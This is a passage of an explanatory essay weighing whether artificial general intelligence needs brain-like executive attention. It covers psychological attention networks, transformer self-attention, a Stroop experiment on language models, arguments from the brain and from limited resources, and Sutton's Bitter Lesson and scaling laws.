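# Does artificial general intelligence need brain-like attention? The case for and against a brain-inspired route

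## Two meanings of attention and three meanings of necessary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. The best-known AI systems today are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece. Nearly all of them use one neural network design, the transformer, whose central operation is called "attention". Psychologists use the same word for the brain's selection of some information to process at the expense of the rest. Some cognitive scientists think AGI will not arrive until machines have something like the brain's executive control, the part of human attention that keeps behaviour on a goal. Others expect that ability to come with more computation and training, and a third group thinks AGI needs the ability but does not have to achieve it the way the brain does. Much of this dispute depends on what people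 mean by "attention" and "necessary", and on what they count as AGI.

### What counts as AGI

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to the age of AGI. The same day, the ARC Prize foundation wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, although the model had just set a record on its test. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) attributes such disagreements to differing definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Many people use the term for something less, an AI that does well-specified tasks while a person watches, and Infobae thinks Brockman very probably did too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also announced AGI's arrival, had named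 a definition or a test.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard. They ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt the test batteries that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Those models are now old, but the logic of the test still matters because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. A Google DeepMind team, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), likewise divides general intelligence into ten faculties.

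Whether AGI needs brain-like attention depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means doing most valuable work, a system could qualify while relying on outside software to keep it on task. If AGI means matching an adult's whole cognitive profile, a system that is weak at staying on task does not qualify, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that this standard leaves open how much help the system may get from a prompt. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human yardstick, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. On that view, brain-like attention would matter only if it sped up learning.

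### Human attention and the executive functions

A much-cited 1990 review by Michael Posner and Steven Petersen divided human attention among three brain networks, which handle alerting, orienting and executive control. Petersen and Posner (2012), in *The Attention System of the Human Brain: 20 Years After*, kept the division after two decades of brain imaging. Alerting makes a person ready to react, as when a commuter hears a chime on a railway platform and is ready before she knows what to react to. In the laboratory, a warning signal shortens people's reaction times without giving them any better information about the target. Orienting gives priority to one place or one sense, as when the commuter looks up at the departures board. Executive control keeps her on the platform when her usual train pulls in on a day when she needs a different one. Petersen and Posner link it to the anterior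 cingulate, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, which becomes active when someone has to withhold a dominant response and make a weaker one.

Two details of Petersen and Posner's account are relevant to machines. First, they treat the attention system as anatomically separate from the systems that process stimuli, make decisions and produce actions, though it influences them. Second, researchers still disagree about how the executive part works, so anyone who wants to copy the brain's executive control must first choose a theory of it. In one theory they review, the anterior cingulate monitors for conflict and works with areas at the side of the frontal lobes to resolve it. Another proposes two distinct control networks.

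Executive control also seems to be the part of attention in which humans stand out. Posner (2023), in *The Evolution and Future Development of Attention Networks*, compares species. A cue in the right place speeds responses by 25 to 30 milliseconds in people, monkeys, rats and mice, but people handle conflict much better than monkeys do. The classic test of conflict is the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a colour word while ignoring what the word says. Monkeys make about 25% errors on a version adapted for them, even after many weeks of training, while undergraduates make under 3% on conflict trials after less than one session. Children improve abruptly. On a related test, in which items on either side of the target call for the wrong response, six-year-olds err on 23.6% of conflict trials and seven-year-olds on 5.9%. Six-year-olds are very capable general intelligences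 by most standards, so executive control evidently comes in degrees rather than marking the threshold of human-level cognition, and a claim that AGI needs it should specify how much.

Psychologists also speak of executive functions, a wider family of goal-directed abilities. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, studied three of them:

- Inhibition is the deliberate suppression of a dominant response, as when someone in January starts to write last year's date and stops. The Stroop task is the standard example.
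- Updating is the replacement of old information in working memory with newer, more relevant information. A shopper who keeps a running total does it with every item.
- Shifting is moving back and forth between tasks. A parent who helps one child with fractions and another with spelling pays a small cost in time at each switch.

They gave 137 students nine simple tasks, three per function, and used a statistical model to extract what the tasks for each function had in common. The three functions were moderately correlated but clearly separable. Researchers still use this division, for instance in *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, a study of adolescents and adults.

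Miyake and colleagues warn that a low score on a single test does not by itself demonstrate a weak executive function, because an executive function can only be observed when it acts on some other process, such as reading or seeing colours. The same warning applies to machines. The paper also leaves open whether the mind inhibits a dominant response by suppressing it or by boosting the weaker one until it is the stronger, since the data fit both. This will matter later, because critics of transformers stress the difference between inhibiting a response and merely giving it less weight.

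### Self-attention, step by step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. During training, the model receives enormous quantities of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, its learned internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Developers usually add further training that rewards good answers. They compare the resulting models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score can depend heavily on the software around the model. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's interactive puzzles with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

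The word "attention" entered this field through machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, so they translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network go back to the source for every word it produced. It scored each source word for relevance, converted the scores into weights that sum to one, and took the weighted average of the source vectors. To produce "zone" in "zone économique européenne", for example, the network drew on "Area" in "European Economic Area", skipping the two words before it. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the score for agreement with human translations from 17.82 to 26.75. They introduced the name as an informal description of this search step,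 writing that "intuitively" the part of the network that produced the translation had a mechanism of attention, because it decided which parts of the source to attend to.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw out the rest of the older machinery and built the transformer around this step. In self-attention the tokens of a single text consult one another. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which yields three new vectors. Loosely, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what it offers to other tokens' searches, and the value is the content it hands over if they pick it. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all the tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula

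$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ compares every query with every key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, so a good match gives a high score. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Multiplying by V then blends the values in those proportions.

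Take the three tokens "the river bank", and suppose the network is working out a new vector for "bank". Let the query of "bank" be (1, 1, 0, 2), so that $d_k$ is 4 and its square root is 2. Let the values have just two entries, of which the first tracks money and the second water. (Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, and few of them are so easy to label.)

| Token | Key | Score against the query | Score ÷ 2 | Share after softmax | Value |
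|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| bank | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The blend comes to about (1.2, 7.9). The vector for "bank" started out balanced between money and water and now leans mostly toward water, because "river" supplied two thirds of the blend. Dividing the scores by 2 keeps the shares from becoming too uneven; without it, "river" would have supplied 87%. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with long vectors, large raw scores would push softmax to extremes where training can barely adjust anything. Their original model ran eight of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and stacked them in multiple layers.

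Nothing in the formula represents a goal. If the text begins with an instruction to name an ink colour, the values of the instruction's tokens are blended in the same way as those of the words that distract from it. Which has more influence depends on the learned weights and the rest of the text. Softmax also cannot exclude a distractor completely. If the score of "river" doubles to 8, "the" still keeps nearly 2% of the mixture. Vaswani and colleagues did add one hard block to the transformer, to stop the model from looking ahead. They set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into exactly zero. But this block depends only on a token's position, not on its relevance to a task.

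*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, draws a similar contrast between self-attention, which rates how strongly pairs of words are related, and human attention, which modulates processing according to expectation and will. If self-attention resembles any of Posner and Petersen's networks, it is orienting, since it gives some inputs priority over others. But the resemblance is loose, because the network computes each input's share of attention from the same vectors it is processing, with no separate system to set it.

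A transformer may still be able to pursue a goal even though the formula doesn't contain one. The formula describes one operation, and a trained model chains many of them together with other layers in between. An equation for a single neuron doesn't contain a goal either. The formula shows only that if a transformer holds on to an instruction, it learned to do so in training, since no part of the design is there for that purpose.

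### Necessary in what sense

*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which two language models from 2024 stopped following the Stroop instruction as the lists of words grew longer. Dolan wrote that the findings suggest current AI lacks the executive control necessary for true AGI. "Necessary" can mean at least three things here.

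Executive control may be necessary for AGI as an ability, as a mechanism or as a step. If it is necessary as an ability, any AGI must be able, by whatever means, to keep to a goal when something in front of it pulls strongly towards another response. If it is necessary as a mechanism, which is a stronger claim, an AGI must contain a dedicated component that works as the brain's executive control does. If it is necessary as a step, AGI will not arrive until someone makes a specific advance in attention mechanisms.

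A sailing boat shows how the three meanings of "necessary" differ. To cross an ocean, a boat must hold its course against wind and waves, so that ability is necessary. A helmsman is one mechanism for providing it, but some boats with long keels and well-balanced sails can hold a course for hours with nobody at the tiller because of their overall shape, so they don't need that mechanism. Even if a boat did need a steering device, inventing one might not be a necessary step, because the device could already be on sale and the boat could be stuck in port for lack of food.

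The same distinctions apply to AI. Suketu Patel, a psychologist in training at the City University of New York who ran the Stroop experiment with two colleagues, told Dolan that the models are limited because they lack an explicit mechanism that enforces a goal from the outset. Patel granted that with more training data the models could probably handle longer lists. But he thinks this would give them only a skill specific to the task, whereas people have a general form of control that does not depend on heavy training. If a model without such a mechanism kept to its goals across unfamiliar tasks as well as people do, that would refute his claim about mechanism but would not affect the claim about ability. The Transmitter expects AI to keep diverging from neuroscience, arguing that the brain's way of producing intelligence is not the only one.

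Scaffolding complicates even the claim about ability. It is the written reasoning, code, tools or surrounding software that help a model do what it cannot do in a direct answer. Patel reported that models tend to solve the Stroop task perfectly when they run code, but he regards this as avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision so as not to read the words. People who define AGI by the work it gets done have little reason to object to the code, but those who want it to match the adult mind do have a reason, at least if the code replaces a faculty the model lacks.

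Even if Patel is right that an AGI needs a dedicated controller, building one may not be the step that delays AGI. Ordinary training might form a controller inside a network, or engineers might assemble one from existing parts. The delay would then come from something else, such as the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found so weak. Conversely, AGI might depend on a new attention mechanism not based on the brain, such as a way to run self-attention over very long texts with less computation.

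## The case for building in executive control like the brain's

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan ran the Stroop experiment on language models and have drawn conclusions about AGI from it in wording of varying strength. In January 2025 Patel wrote on Bluesky (suketupatel.bsky.social, 2025) that the current transformer design "may be a dead end for AGI". Two months later, in the conference abstract *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) wrote that mechanisms like those of biological attention "could be crucial" on the way to AGI. In the journal version of June 2026, they suggest that incorporating such mechanisms "is crucial" (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*).

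### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the argument of Patel, Wang and Fan runs like this:

1. A generally intelligent agent must be able to make its goal win over a strong habit, whatever the context.
2. People do this by top-down control. The goal sets the priority among competing responses from the outset and keeps the habitual response inhibited.
3. Self-attention can only give the competing signals more or less weight, so the habit wins once there is enough interference.
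4. Extra training would give a model control over the tasks it had practised, without giving it control in general.

*AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, concludes that AGI needs a dedicated mechanism for executive control, like the brain's. Its evidence that self-attention falls short is a Stroop experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on incongruent lists fell from 91% at five words to 15% at forty.

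Patel described the difference between brains and transformers to Dolan as one between a hard and a soft constraint. In an invented example, a model has to name the ink color of the word RED, printed in blue. The habit of reading gives "red" a score of 4, while the ink gives "blue" a score of 2 and the instruction adds 3, for a total of 5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73% for "blue" and 27% for "red", so the model will probably get it right. If a long list of other words then strengthens the reading habit by 2 points, "red" scores 6 and the probability of "blue" drops to 27%. The instruction is a soft constraint because it holds only while it outweighs the habit. A hard constraint would work like the mask that stops a transformer from looking ahead. It would set the score of "red" to minus infinity, so "blue" would get all the probability however strong the habit became.

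But human control is not hard in this strict sense. Undergraduates make a few errors on conflict trials, and six-year-olds make many. In an experiment by Fan's own laboratory with 88 students, described below, people took on average 144 milliseconds longer to report the direction of an arrow when the arrows around it pointed the other way. It is hard to see why they would be slower if they had shut out the surrounding arrows from the start. Patel could answer that the delay is the time it takes to impose the constraint. But Miyake and colleagues could not tell from their data whether people suppress the dominant response or boost the weaker one. If people boost the weaker one, human control is itself a soft constraint, though a much stronger one than a transformer's. The brain and the transformer would then differ only in degree, which is a weaker reason to demand a new kind of component.

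The premise about training matters most to the conclusion. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still expect a network to learn general control from enough varied examples. Patel calls this the implicit wager behind scaling and expects it to fail, although he concedes that more data could probably fix the Stroop task itself. The Stroop experiment does not test whether he is right. A suitable experiment would train a model on some conflict tasks and then test it on quite different ones, such as choosing the numeral in larger type when the other numeral has the larger value. It is also not obvious that people acquire control with little training. Patel says that humans develop it over time, and children need about seven years of being told to do one thing while wanting to do another before they handle conflict well.

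Patel also said that few tasks share the Stroop task's dynamic, in which one response is strongly activated in advance. This makes the Stroop task a clean test, since little else could explain a failure. But if few tasks are like it, a system could fail it and still do most of what people want from AGI. Patel cares about the failure because he expects the same weakness to matter in long projects, where a system must stay on task across many interactions. He calls executive control essential for such work, and his group has begun exploring ways to build it into current designs.

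Other critics think transformers lack more than executive control. *Neurodevelopment as blueprint*, a 2026 paper that takes infant development as a model for AGI, lists three gaps: transformers have no separate memory store like the hippocampus, no identifiable equivalent of the prefrontal cortex for planning, and no grounding in the physical world. The complaint about planning is partly out of date. The paper says that a transformer has to complete all its reasoning in a single pass through the network, but today's models write out intermediate reasoning, and each token they write takes a new pass that can use and correct what came before. This doesn't answer Patel's objection, because he regards written reasoning as scaffolding around a base model that still makes the errors.

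### Control and intelligence in people

We hardly need an experiment to show that an agent with strong habits must have some way to act against them when its goals require it. Evidence from people can show how much of general intelligence depends on this ability.

Brain damage provides the most direct evidence. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* reports that people who lose part of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, whose activity encodes goals and instructions, tend to do whatever they do most often, even when told to do something else. In one study, patients with damage to the underside of this region tried to find their way to new destinations, both in the laboratory and in a more natural setting. When they failed, they frequently ended up at familiar places instead. Most people have had a mild version of this experience,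 such as setting out for the shop on a Saturday and ending up on the road to work.

Fan's group has also studied differences among healthy people. *Testing a Cognitive Control Model of Human Intelligence* (Chen, Spagna and colleagues, 2019) asked whether people with better cognitive control, defined as the coordination of thought and action under uncertainty, score higher on intelligence tests. The study recruited 151 psychology students and kept 88, after excluding 41 with less than 15 years of education in the United States and 22 who performed poorly on the tasks. Each student took a standard IQ test and two tests of control. In one, five arrows appeared for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, and the student said which way most of them pointed. A three-to-two split takes more mental work than five arrows pointing the same way, so the test estimates how much information a person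 can handle per second. The other was the arrow task with the 144-millisecond delay, which is closely related to the Stroop task.

IQ correlated at 0.39 with the first test and at 0.30 with the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly. These correlations are modest. When squared, they show that the tests account for about 15% and 9% of the differences in IQ, respectively. But Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the underlying ability that the two tests have in common, and this estimate of cognitive control correlated with IQ at 0.84. It correlated at 0.80 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by abstraction, and at only 0.40 with crystallised intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge.

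It helps to see where the jump from 0.3 or 0.4 to 0.84 comes from. Each test measures control with a lot of noise, and noise drags correlations down, so the model works out how high the correlation would be without it. Let *a* and *b* be the correlations of the two tests with underlying control, and let *r* be the correlation of control with IQ. If the tests relate to one another and to IQ only through control, then *ab* is the correlation between the two tests, which was 0.22, while *ar* is 0.39 and *br* is 0.30. Hence

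$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.30}{0.22}} \approx 0.73$$

The full model also corrects for noise in the IQ test, which helps raise the figure to 0.84. The estimate depends heavily on the 0.22 correlation between the two tests of control, which has a standard error of about 0.1 with 88 people. If the true value were 0.32, *r* would be 0.60, and if it were 0.12, *r* would be 0.99. Chen and colleagues' Bayesian test was inconclusive about whether the two tests correlate at all. So the study supports a real link between control and intelligence but provides little information about its strength. A smaller study from the same group, with 27 people whose IQs averaged about 125, found a raw correlation of 0.55 for the majority-of-arrows test.

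It is also unclear whether the link to IQ comes from cognitive control or from working memory. In the same data, working memory correlated with IQ at 0.87, and with cognitive control at 0.96 in one model and 1.00 in another, so the two were almost the same thing statistically. Chen and colleagues think that control is the common core, because their arrow tests require people to store very little. They cite a 1999 study by the psychologist Randall Engle and colleagues. Engle is associated with the theory of executive attention, which holds that people with a large working memory reason better because they can control their attention. Chen and colleagues report that, in the 1999 study, the executive part of working memory accounted for its relationship with fluid intelligence, and simple storage did not. This fits Fan's view well, although it concerns control in a wider sense than overriding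 a habit.

In the narrower sense, Patel's argument is in tension with his own group's earlier work. Chen and colleagues note that previous studies found only a weak relationship, and sometimes none, between fluid intelligence and inhibition, measured with tasks such as the Stroop. Those studies found a strong relationship between fluid intelligence and updating, the executive function that keeps working memory current. Chen and colleagues suggested that the Stroop task may tap less of the core of the executive functions. Seven years later, Fan's group relied on the Stroop task as the gold standard for testing executive control in machines.

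*Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* gives a further reason for caution. Its experiments used situations that call for little or no executive control. In the first, people looked at words and coloured objects while electrodes recorded a brain response. The difference in timing between the responses to colours and to words correlated with how much the words interfered with colour naming in the Stroop task. Another experiment used an illusion in which a target in plain view seems to disappear. Paying closer attention to the target makes it vanish more often, so if Stroop differences came from executive control, people with little interference should have seen more disappearances, but they saw fewer. Stroop performance therefore seems to depend a good deal on how fast people process words and colours.

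The Stroop task could still detect a missing ability in machines, even if it reveals little about differences among people who have that ability. Similarly, the top line of an optician's chart can't be used to rank people by eyesight, because nearly everyone can read it, but someone who can't has a serious problem. If the task is used this way, though, Patel cannot rely on the correlations between control and IQ to show that the ability the models lack is the one that matters for intelligence.

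A more basic objection applies to all of the human evidence. The 88 students and the patients with brain damage all have brains of one basic design, so studies of them can show which parts of that design limit its performance or keep it working, but not what a different design would require. Similarly, petrol cars with larger engines usually have higher top speeds, and a petrol car won't move without its cylinders, but electric cars can be fast with no cylinders at all. Luo (2025) draws a more modest lesson from the human research. It treats cognitive control as a valuable thing to look for in AI systems, and reports that a limited form of it may have emerged in models that process both images and text.

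### The argument from limited resources

An older argument for attention in AGI rests on limited resources rather than psychological tests. Helgason (2013), in *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Reykjavík University, uses "attention" to mean the management of a system's mental resources. The everyday world produces far more information than any system can process in the time available. Tasks have deadlines, and the world keeps changing while the system thinks. The system must therefore select what to process and what to ignore, so Helgason concludes that an attention mechanism is an "absolute necessity" for AGI.

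Ordinary software copes without an attention mechanism, Helgason argues, because its designers have decided beforehand which data matters. He imagines a security system that watches twenty video cameras, which together produce about 1.3 gigabytes of data per second. The designers know its only job is to find and identify people, so they can have it discard everything else immediately. If a person appears in one frame out of ten, and the useful features take up an eighth of the frame, about 16.5 megabytes per second remain, one eightieth of the original stream. Designers can't do this for an AGI because they don't know in advance what its tasks will be. It has to work out for itself what is relevant to its current goal while staying alert to unexpected events.

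Choosing what to process also uses resources. Helgason discusses a 1989 proposal by Stuart Russell and colleagues in which a program treats computations as actions and chooses among them by their expected usefulness, taking into account the time each one takes. Helgason points out that the program doesn't have time to estimate the usefulness of every possible computation. Helgason's own design therefore relies on shortcuts, such as using past experience to decide which processes get priority.

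This is a stronger argument for necessity than the one from human correlations, because it applies to any design with finite resources, which includes every real machine. Helgason grants that a system with infinite processing power could in theory meet its deadlines without attention, though he thinks the result would differ considerably from human intelligence. More hardware only changes how selective a system has to be, and a system that works slowly on documents in a data centre can be less selective than a robot in traffic.

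But the argument establishes a different need from Patel's. The models in the Stroop experiment went wrong because they read the words when they should have named the colours, not because they were short of resources. Patel noted on Bluesky that the longer lists did not reach any limit on image processing, and that the models could read the words almost perfectly when asked. A system could be excellent at deciding where to use its computation and still have this problem. In Posner and Petersen's terms, much of what Helgason describes is closer to orienting and alerting than to executive control.

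Self-attention does not do the job Helgason had in mind either. It compares every token with itself and all the earlier ones before working out their shares, which takes about 500,000 comparisons in each operation for a text of 1,000 tokens. Giving a token a share near zero saves no work, because the network has already scored it.

Helgason took useful ideas from psychology, but he thought it irrational to reproduce the limitations of a biological medium in a computer. He also argued against treating attention as a separate part that engineers could add to an existing system, because managing resources affects almost everything a system does. So he agrees with Patel that designers must deal with attention in the architecture, but he would disagree about using the brain's version, and perhaps about having a dedicated component at all.

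### The brain as a guide

A broader reason to imitate the brain is that it works. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued that a better understanding of biological brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines. Fast Forward Labs' *Neuroscience-inspired AI* (2017) reasons that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, but that few of the vast number of possible designs work, so it makes sense to take guidance from the one we know does.

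Researchers in NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI, still make this argument. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, call the brain the only universally agreed example of intelligence, though not necessarily its upper limit. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if its behaviour can be mistaken for a person's. The test Feather and colleagues propose would also require a model's internal activity to be as close to a brain's as one individual's brain activity is to another's.

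This is a sensible reason to search near the brain, but a much weaker reason to copy any particular part of it, because knowing that the brain works doesn't tell us which of its features make it work. Not all advocates of NeuroAI start from executive control. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the real one. They want to shift the focus from language and game playing to abilities that all animals share, which are the product of more than 500 million years of evolution. Posner's comparison of species suggests that handling conflict well is a human strength that even monkeys largely lack. Someone who follows Zador and colleagues would therefore work first on what a mouse can do, and only much later on Patel's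 problem.

The other main reason to look to the brain is that doing so has worked before. Zador and colleagues describe neuroscience as an essential driver of progress in AI and credit the origins of the current boom mainly to researchers trying to understand how brains compute. The standard example begins in 1962, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to simple patterns in one small part of the visual field, and others that respond to the same pattern over a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a neural network with layers of both kinds of unit, which could recognise a pattern wherever it appeared. Yann LeCun and colleagues then trained networks with a similar structure to read handwritten digits, and descendants of those networks dominated computer vision in the 2010s. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) cites all three steps.

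Memory is a second example. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences and replays them, and the cortex slowly learns general patterns from them. DeepMind's Atari-playing program similarly saved its past moves and trained on random samples of them, so that it did not learn only from what had just happened. Hassabis expected an extended version of the theory to keep providing a framework for research, including research towards AGI, according to a Cell Press release reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*.

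These examples show that copying from the brain can work, but not how often it does, because people remember the successes. The most important counterexample is the transformer, since self-attention came out of work on machine translation and has little in common with the brain's attention beyond the name. The successful examples also copied the brain only loosely. Fukushima took an organising principle from the visual cortex, and LeCun's networks learned their weights by a procedure that owed little to it. If executive control followed the same pattern, engineers would borrow a general idea, perhaps that one part of a system should set priorities for the others, and find their own way to implement it.

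In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design of roughly this kind for a machine that plans by predicting the results of its actions. One module perceives the state of the world, and another, the world model, predicts what will happen next. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, an actor searches for the actions that score best, and a short-term memory stores the states and their scores. The configurator acts as the executive, taking input from the other modules and adjusting them to the task. For making tea, it would prime perception to watch the kettle and set the cost module to score how close the machine is to a finished cup.

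LeCun's reason for including a configurator is different from Patel's. LeCun wants one world model to serve many tasks, so that what the machine learns in one task helps with the next, and a shared model needs something to set it up for each task. Sharing one model also means the machine can think deliberately about only one task at a time, and LeCun suggested that people may have this limit for the same reason. On this account, executive control is useful because it lets a mind reuse its knowledge, and suppressing habits is a by-product. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a complicated task into smaller goals, which is a large part of what executive control is for.

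## The case that more computation and training will suffice

Suketu Patel rejects scaling because he expects training to give a model particular skills but not general control. People who think more computation and training will suffice expect general control to come from training too. They can point to a long record of researchers who built human ways of thinking into machines and were then outperformed by simpler methods that used more computation.

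### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, reviewed that record in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded that general methods that exploit computation have been "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. During a project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available soon afterwards, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

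Sutton gave four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode what strong players understand about the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical systems beat those with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision spent years designing detectors for edges and other features by hand, until networks that learned their own features did better.

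In each case, according to Sutton, researchers had built in "how we think we think". This pleased them and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. A dedicated module for executive control looks like another example, especially as psychologists still disagree about how executive control works in humans. If the pattern holds, such a module would raise scores on tests like the Stroop task for a few years, and then larger networks without one would score higher.

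Sutton's argument allows some built-in structure. He wanted researchers to build in what he called meta-methods, general procedures such as search and learning that can discover the world's complexity, and to leave out simple human ideas about the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects or symmetries. It isn't clear which category a controller for goals belongs in. Engineers who wrote rules about which impulses to suppress would be building in contents. But a component that learned which goal should take priority, and that improved with more computation, would be consistent with Sutton's essay, and LeCun's configurator might be such a component.

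The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected that people had designed an important part of the winning vision networks, which apply the same detectors all over an image and so don't have to learn separately to recognize a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Fukushima took this principle from the visual cortex. A year later, however, a Google team used a transformer with almost none of this structure on images. It did worse than the older networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. Built-in structure substituted for data in this case, which suggests that a built-in controller might be most useful where training examples are scarce.

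In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede language models. He said that language models imitate people, have no real goals of their own, and learn from what people wrote instead of from the results of their own actions. He granted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge, as the losing systems did in his four cases. Sutton and Suketu Patel both doubt that today's language models lead to AGI, but Sutton proposes a different way of learning, without a controller copied from the brain.

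### A scaling law, worked through

The lesson of Sutton's essay is qualitative, while the quantitative case rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over text the model did not see in training.

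In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that this average falls as a power law in computation, in data and in the number of weights. The programming podcast CoRecursive reprints their plots. For computation *C*, the law has the form

$$L = aC^{-0.05}$$

where *a* is a constant and 0.05 is approximately the exponent they measured. With ten times the computation, the loss is multiplied by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power 20, or about a million times the computation.

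The 11% figure depends on the form of the law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that Kaplan's team had recommended models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that size and data should grow together. They also fitted a formula with a floor, the minimum loss that remains because no one can predict text perfectly. By their formula, a tenfold increase in computation for a model like their 70-billion-weight Chinchilla would cut total loss by only about 4%, but the part above the floor by 29%. Both laws predict that loss will keep falling, but that each further reduction will take much more computation.

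Abilities can still appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, partly because the loss is an average over tokens and most tokens are easy. Suppose a model has to remember an instruction from much earlier in the text to predict one token in every thousand. If it learns to do this and the probability it assigns to those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, their loss drops by 2.2 but the average drops by only 0.0022. The model would have gained something close to the ability that Suketu Patel says it lacks, with little visible change in the loss curve.

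The effect is stronger on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from an error, will complete a forty-step task about 13% of the time. At 99% per step it completes 67% of such tasks, and at 99.9% it completes 96%. Gradual gains in per-step accuracy will therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who measures only finished tasks.

There is also a more general reason to expect better prediction to give a model other abilities. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as compression. A model that predicts unseen text better has found more of the structure behind it, and can use that structure in other tasks. But we can't predict from this argument which structure the model will find next.

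OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the same point in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published in November 2026 with its record of pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. That is encouraging for anyone who expects executive control to emerge, since surprising abilities have emerged before, but it also means that the loss curve can't show when it will.

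### What developers now scale

Developers also use extra computation after pretraining. One use is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever it did in successful attempts. Another is letting models write longer chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more computation per question.

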